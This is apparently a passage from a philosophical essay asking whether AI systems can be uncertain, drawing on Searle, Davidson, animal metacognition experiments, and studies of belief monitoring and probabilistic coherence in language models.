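In 1990, the philosopher John Searle argued that a state can be about something only if it is conscious or could become conscious. He started from the fact that people think of things under some aspects and not others. Someone who has never learned chemistry can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H₂O, although the two are the same stuff. Searle held that facts about brain activity and behaviour can't fully capture this difference, since whatever leads a person to water also leads them to H₂O. When the desire is conscious, the person thinks of the stuff as water, and that makes it a desire for water rather than for H₂O. While a desire is unconscious, he thought, there is only brain activity, so it can be a desire for water in particular only because it could become conscious.

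On this view, a doctor who is asleep can still doubt a diagnosis. A machine that could never be conscious would have no doubts, beliefs or desires, so Searle's condition isn't specific to uncertainty. Terence Horgan, John Tienson and others have since defended the related view that the most basic way for a state to be about something depends on experience.

A functionalist can reply that the desire for water and the desire for H₂O do have different effects. Someone who has never learned chemistry would reach for a bottle labelled "water" and ignore one labelled "H₂O". Searle could answer that this choice is only evidence of the desire and doesn't make it a desire for water. They disagree about what makes a mental state the state it is, which no experiment on a machine would settle.

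Another argument is specific to uncertainty. *Uncertainty Monitoring and Metacognition by Animals*, a review of psychological experiments, begins with the human capacity to feel consciously uncertain. If uncertainty were this feeling, a machine without experiences might have beliefs without ever being uncertain.

But people can doubt something without feeling doubtful, and can feel doubtful about something they don't doubt. Even while she is asleep, Nora is uncertain whether she has won the lottery. A man may feel calm on an old ladder and say he trusts it, yet test every rung. Someone who has checked the stove three times may know it is off and still feel unsure on the way to work. Ramsey pointed out in 1926 that people often have hardly any feeling about the things they believe most strongly, because they take them for granted.

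These examples count against the view that uncertainty is a feeling, but not against Searle's view, since the sleeper and the man on the ladder could both become aware of their doubts.

Someone who accepts Searle's condition can still study machines using a thinner notion of uncertainty, similar to Chalmers's generalized attitudes. Rosa allows for such a technical notion, and Chalmers notes that Schwitzgebel introduced "belief*", a redefined version of belief, for the same purpose. A thin notion covers much of what users care about, such as whether a system checks before it acts, but leaves out what it is like to be in doubt. So finding that a machine is uncertain in this sense would not show that its doubts trouble it, or that it has any welfare they could affect.

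### The concept of a mistake

Donald Davidson argued in the 1970s and 1980s that nobody can have beliefs without the concept of belief. In one example, a man believes that he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and is surprised to find no coin. Davidson took the man's surprise to mean that he notices a contrast between what he believed and what he now believes, which requires understanding that a belief can be mistaken. Davidson thought that creatures acquire this understanding only by communicating in a language, so he denied that dogs have beliefs. He also thought that all other attitudes depend on belief, so his condition applies to hoping and wanting as much as to being uncertain.

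The description of surprise is the weak point. A dog that looks for its ball behind a chair and finds nothing may react to the mismatch between what it expected and what it sees, without thinking that its expectation was false. Similarly, the tiger agent lowers its credence from 0.85 to 0.5 when a second sound comes from the other side, without representing that it was wrong.

A doctor who allows that a patient might not have flu is thinking about the patient rather than about her own beliefs. So although being unsure seems to involve allowing that one could be mistaken, this may not make Davidson's condition more plausible for uncertainty than for belief. In *Comparative Metacognition*, Carruthers and Williams (2019) distinguish thoughts about the world, such as that the left-hand line is longer, from metacognition, which is thought about one's own thoughts, such as that one is uncertain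 whether the line is longer. Rosa's examples of small children and animals suggested that uncertainty doesn't require metacognition.

If uncertainty did require metacognition, it might require consciousness too. Comstock (2019) argues that metacognition is always conscious, since it is hard to see how anyone could think about their own thoughts without being conscious of doing so. Proust (2019) discusses the claim that knowing what one knows requires concepts of mental states and of knowledge, and suggests that the claim is tempting partly because the prefix "meta" makes people expect a thought about a thought.

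### Animals that decline hard trials

In 1995, the psychologist J. David Smith and colleagues trained a dolphin to make one response to a tone of 2,100 hertz and another to any lower tone. A third response let it decline the trial. The dolphin declined mostly when a tone was only slightly lower than 2,100 hertz and so hard to distinguish from it. It also hesitated and wavered most at these pitches.

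Researchers later gave similar tasks to macaque monkeys. In a typical version, a monkey judges whether a pattern of dots is dense or sparse. A correct answer earns a reward, and a wrong one leads to a dull wait before the next trial. The monkey can also choose a symbol that takes it straight to the next trial. Most macaques choose this symbol more often as the judgement gets harder. People who do the same task behave similarly and say they opted out because they knew they were unsure. According to Smith et al. (2019), the researchers hoped these experiments would help show whether animals are conscious, but for years the response was mostly criticism of the experiments themselves.

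In 2008, Carruthers argued that the animals need no knowledge of their own minds, only beliefs and desires of different strengths. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 to a monkey, a wait −1 and an immediate new trial 0.2. If the monkey is 90% confident that the pattern is dense, answering has an expected value of

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8,

so it answers. If it is only 55% confident, answering is worth 0.1, so it opts out. The monkey needs some confidence about the pattern and some expectation of what will follow, but no thought about its confidence.

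Carruthers and Williams also doubt that people's explanations of their own choices tell us much. People readily interpret behaviour, including their own, in terms of mental states, and are poor at identifying which of their thoughts caused them to act. A person may well have opted out because they were uncertain and only noticed it when asked.

Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2009), in *Metacognition is prior*, reply that Carruthers relies on the oldest experiments. A later study separated monkeys' choices from the rewards and penalties for particular patterns, and the monkeys still opted out when they found the task hard. This is good evidence that they had not merely learned to avoid certain patterns, but weaker evidence against Carruthers, since a monkey could still be more or less confident about the pattern in front of it.

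Couchman and colleagues also cite capuchin monkeys, which easily learned to use a third response for patterns of medium density but almost never used the opt-out response, although they had been rewarded in ways that should have taught them to. Couchman and colleagues conclude that opting out requires something beyond thoughts about the pattern. Carruthers and J. Brendan Ritchie suggested instead that capuchins are less sensitive to risk. In the original task, a capuchin that guessed between two answers was right half the time. When researchers offered six answers, so that a guess succeeded less than 20% of the time, the capuchins began to opt out on hard trials. This result supports the risk explanation, but it is also consistent with capuchins being able to monitor their uncertainty and using that ability only when guesses rarely succeed.

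Other experiments test memory. Robert Hampton reported in 2001 that monkeys could decline a memory test before they saw the possible answers, and that they did better on tests they had chosen to take than on tests they couldn't avoid. The difficulty of what was on the screen can't explain this. Carruthers answers that the monkey searches its memory for what it saw earlier, and declines if it finds nothing. On his account, the monkey is trying to answer a question about the picture, not about its own memory.

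Carruthers proposed a mechanism to explain why an animal holds back when two options are almost equally attractive. The mechanism stops the animal from acting on the slightly stronger option and makes it look for more information. Couchman and colleagues object that this is already metacognition, because the mechanism assesses the results of other thinking and changes the animal's strategy. Carruthers and Williams respond that controlling a process is different from representing it. Attention, for instance, controls what people perceive, but nobody regards it as a thought about perception.

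Carruthers and Williams seem right that control alone isn't enough for self-knowledge. They also cite an experiment in which adults did an opt-out task like the monkeys' and one that required them to report their confidence. Their scores on the two tasks were almost uncorrelated. Autistic participants did as well as the others at opting out but worse at reporting their confidence. Carruthers and Williams acknowledge that each task could involve a separate kind of metacognition, but they see little reason to think so.

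Who is right matters less for the question of what uncertainty requires, since macaques are uncertain on either view. Smith and his colleagues think the macaques also know they are uncertain. If Carruthers is right that they don't, self-monitoring isn't a condition for uncertainty.

### Do language models monitor their beliefs?

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested two models for both belief and self-monitoring. They took their criterion from a list of possible indicators of consciousness that Patrick Butlin and colleagues compiled in 2023. To meet this criterion, an agent must form beliefs, choose actions based on them and be strongly disposed to update them in response to metacognitive monitoring.

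The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B questions along with false information, such as a claim attributed to the BBC that the capital of France is New York. While a model reasoned about its answer, they copied its internal representations into a separate prompt that made the model describe them in words. They counted how often the description mentioned Paris and how often it mentioned New York. They treat the difference between the two rates, which ranges from −1 to 1, as a measure of which belief is dominant.

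In Gemma, the median difference was 0.45 in favour of the true answer when the prompt contained no false information, 0.34 when it mentioned the wrong answer in a neutral statement, and −0.35 when it asserted the wrong answer. The assertion had less effect on Llama, whose median differences in the same three conditions were 0.61, 0.49 and 0.21. When the researchers strengthened the representation of the answer a model had not chosen, the balance shifted towards that answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, against 50% by chance. These figures include shifts too small to change the model's answer.

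To test self-monitoring, the researchers showed each model 30 questions, each labeled from 1 to 3 according to how dominant one of the answers had been inside the model. The model had to work out what the labels meant and then label new questions. Accuracy ranged from 34% to 54%, compared with 33% for guessing. The researchers also injected a representation of the wrong answer into Gemma without changing the question. This raised the share of factual questions to which Gemma gave the highest label for that answer from 17% to 47%.

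These results show that the models' internal representations respond to evidence and influence what they answer. It is less clear that these representations are beliefs, because a representation of Paris could come from merely thinking about Paris. The neutral mentions had a much smaller effect than assertions, which partly addresses this worry.

The evidence for self-monitoring is weaker still. Carruthers and Williams's distinction applies here too, because Gemma may have responded to New York, which it was representing, without representing that it believed anything. Injecting New York might just have made Gemma treat the question like the examples in which New York was prominent. The indicator also requires a model to use such monitoring to update its beliefs, and Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues leave open how it would do so. They stress that meeting the indicator would not prove that a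 model is conscious, though on some functionalist theories it would make consciousness more likely.

### Credences that break the rules

Obeying the probability axioms could be required only of credences. A program that stores an open query assigns no probabilities, so it can't break the axioms. Maria can't break them just by wondering what the largest planet is, either.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, give a clear example of a violation. They asked models, in separate sessions, how likely a share's return was to fall within various ranges, measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the share's returns usually vary. One model gave these probabilities:

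| Range of the return | Probability |
|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0.4000 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.3833 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.8167 |

The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, but their probabilities add up to only 0.7833. A bettor could buy a one-dollar ticket on each narrow range for 78.33 cents in total and sell one on the wide range for 81.67 cents. If the return falls within the wide range, the bettor wins a dollar and owes a dollar. Otherwise no ticket pays. Either way, the bettor keeps 3.34 cents.

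Andrews and Sarkar measured incoherence as the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against a model. For each dollar staked, this profit averaged about 0.2 cents against GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of 15 models, and 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent. Irrelevant details in a prompt could increase incoherence tenfold.

In an earlier paper, *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) tested older models on claims that nobody can be sure of, such as that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ. When they asked GPT-4o about a claim and its negation, the two probabilities added up to less than 90% or more than 110% in 59% of cases. GPT-4o gave a more specific version of a claim a lower probability than the original in only 66% of cases, but this figure makes it look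 somewhat worse than it was, because Freedman and Toni counted equal probabilities as failures, though the probability axioms allow them. They conclude that such models cannot yet represent probabilistic beliefs rationally and coherently.

Incoherent answers can come from coherent credences, so they don't by themselves show that these models have no credences at all. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that the judgments of GPT-4 and three other models broke the rules of probability in the same systematic way as people's. They explain the pattern with a theory of human judgement on which people estimate a probability from a few mental samples and then adjust the estimate towards 0.5.

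For example, suppose someone's underlying credences are 0.3 that tomorrow will be cold, 0.2 that it will be rainy but not cold, and 0.5 that it will be cold or rainy. These are coherent, since 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. If the person's average answer to each question is

0.8 × credence + 0.1,

the answers will be 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, and the first two now add up to 0.60. The theory also predicts which rules people will seem to obey. The added 0.1 cancels out in a rule with equally many probabilities on each side, such as P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B), and the average answers of both people and models came close to satisfying this one.

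*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that if a model's reports are incoherent, either its beliefs break the axioms or the measurement method distorts them. Andrews and Sarkar likewise warn that a model's responses may not reflect its beliefs.

### A norm or a definition?

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that incoherence in a model's underlying states could make its credences irrational, but that they would still be credences. They compare a person who has contradictory beliefs with a toaster. The person falls short of standards of rationality, which is possible only because the person has beliefs, whereas no such standards apply to the toaster.

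Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence with a version of the normalised principle that Keeling and Street criticised, which counts only answers that mean yes or no. The definition doesn't guarantee that a model's credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1, and Hofweber and colleagues think it shouldn't.

They support the norm of coherence with an argument from accuracy by the philosopher James Joyce. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 that a patient has flu and 0.6 that the patient doesn't. We can measure its inaccuracy by squaring the distance of each credence from the truth, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Whether or not the patient has flu, the total is

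(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.52.

Joyce proved that for any incoherent credences, there are coherent ones that are closer to the truth whatever happens. For example, credences of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation have a total squared error of 0.52 whether the claim is true or false, while credences of 0.5 and 0.5 have a total squared error of 0.50 in both cases. So anything that aims at the truth has a reason to be coherent.

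Hofweber and colleagues argue that a language model trained only to predict text does not aim at the truth. The function of its internal states is to help with prediction, and a false representation of the world would serve that function if it led to better predictions. They conclude that such a model generally has no beliefs, even if its states represent the world, and that norms of coherence don't apply to it. Training that rewards truthful answers can give the states a new function, and the norms then apply to the model as they do to people. The researchers acknowledge the objection that human raters can only reward what they believe to be true.

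On this argument, whether a state is a belief depends on its history. Two models with identical weights could differ in whether they had beliefs, if one acquired the weights through training for truthfulness and the other by chance. A functionalist who considers only what a state now does would reject that. But the functionalist and a defender of the argument can both accept that coherence is a standard for credences and not part of what makes them credences.

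People's judgements support treating coherence as a standard for opinions rather than a condition for having them. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most participants thought that a woman called Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. Their answers were incoherent, but we don't conclude that they had no opinion about Linda. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) makes the same point about belief in general, that many of the stricter definitions would exclude beliefs that people actually have.

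There must still be some limit. If a model's probability that a patient has flu had no connection at all with its probability that the patient doesn't, no number would be a better description of its confidence than any other. The best recent models are far from this limit. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models records such as a news source's past reports and asked them related questions in separate conversations. For instance, a model might put the probability that the source is careful at 0.7, and the probability that its latest report is true at 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.4 if it is careless. Its probability that the report is true should then be

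0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75.

On average, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from this kind of calculation by 1.5 percentage points and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9.

Potash also asked some questions in three wordings. GLM 5.3's and Gemini 3.8 Flash's answers were about equally incoherent on average. GLM's errors mostly varied with the wording, so averaging its answers across several wordings would reduce them. Many of Gemini's errors persisted across wordings, which suggests that its judgements themselves were inconsistent.

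Coherence doesn't prove that a model has credences, though. Some of Potash's questions gave the models every number they needed, so a model could have calculated each answer correctly without having any settled opinion. Coherence doesn't require uncertainty either. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that all share prices will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

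### More than one interpretation

Coherence may also help determine which attitudes an AI agent has. A 2026 conference abstract, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, argues that without strict assumptions about rationality, nothing may determine this. The argument goes back to the philosopher W. V. Quine and to Davidson. Several incompatible sets of attitudes may make equally good sense of the agent's behaviour and internal organisation, and interpretivists have no other basis for choosing between them. If so, a log of the agent's beliefs and desires, which Chalmers hopes researchers will be able to produce, would partly reflect the choices of whoever compiled it. The abstract concludes that we must either reject interpretivism or justify constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

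If the argument is sound, it applies to every attitude, including uncertainty. Suppose a diagnostic program declines to name a patient's disease. It might be 70% confident of flu and regard a mistake as four times as bad as a correct answer is good, so it should answer only if it is at least 80% confident. Or it might be 95% confident and regard a mistake as 30 times as bad, so it should answer only if it is at least about 97% confident.

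Requiring perfect rationality would not help much, because both interpretations make the program rational, and real systems often aren't, as the experiments on incoherence show. More evidence about the program helps more. If it gives a 70% probability when asked, and accepts or refuses bets accordingly, the first interpretation looks better. Researchers can also examine a program's internal states. Chalmers notes that Davidson allowed an interpreter to use only facts about behaviour, but researchers who study an AI system with open weights are much closer to Lewis's interpreter, who knew every physical fact about Karl.

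Some indeterminacy would probably remain, as it does for people. But the available interpretations might differ on how confident a system is while all implying that it is uncertain. For example, one might put the diagnostic program's confidence at 70% and another at 95%, and both leave room for doubt. An interpretation on which it is certain of flu but dislikes answering would be plausible only if the program declined clear cases as often as ambiguous ones. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that highly capable models are usefully described as having beliefs, and that more capable models' outputs are generally easier to predict from inferred beliefs.
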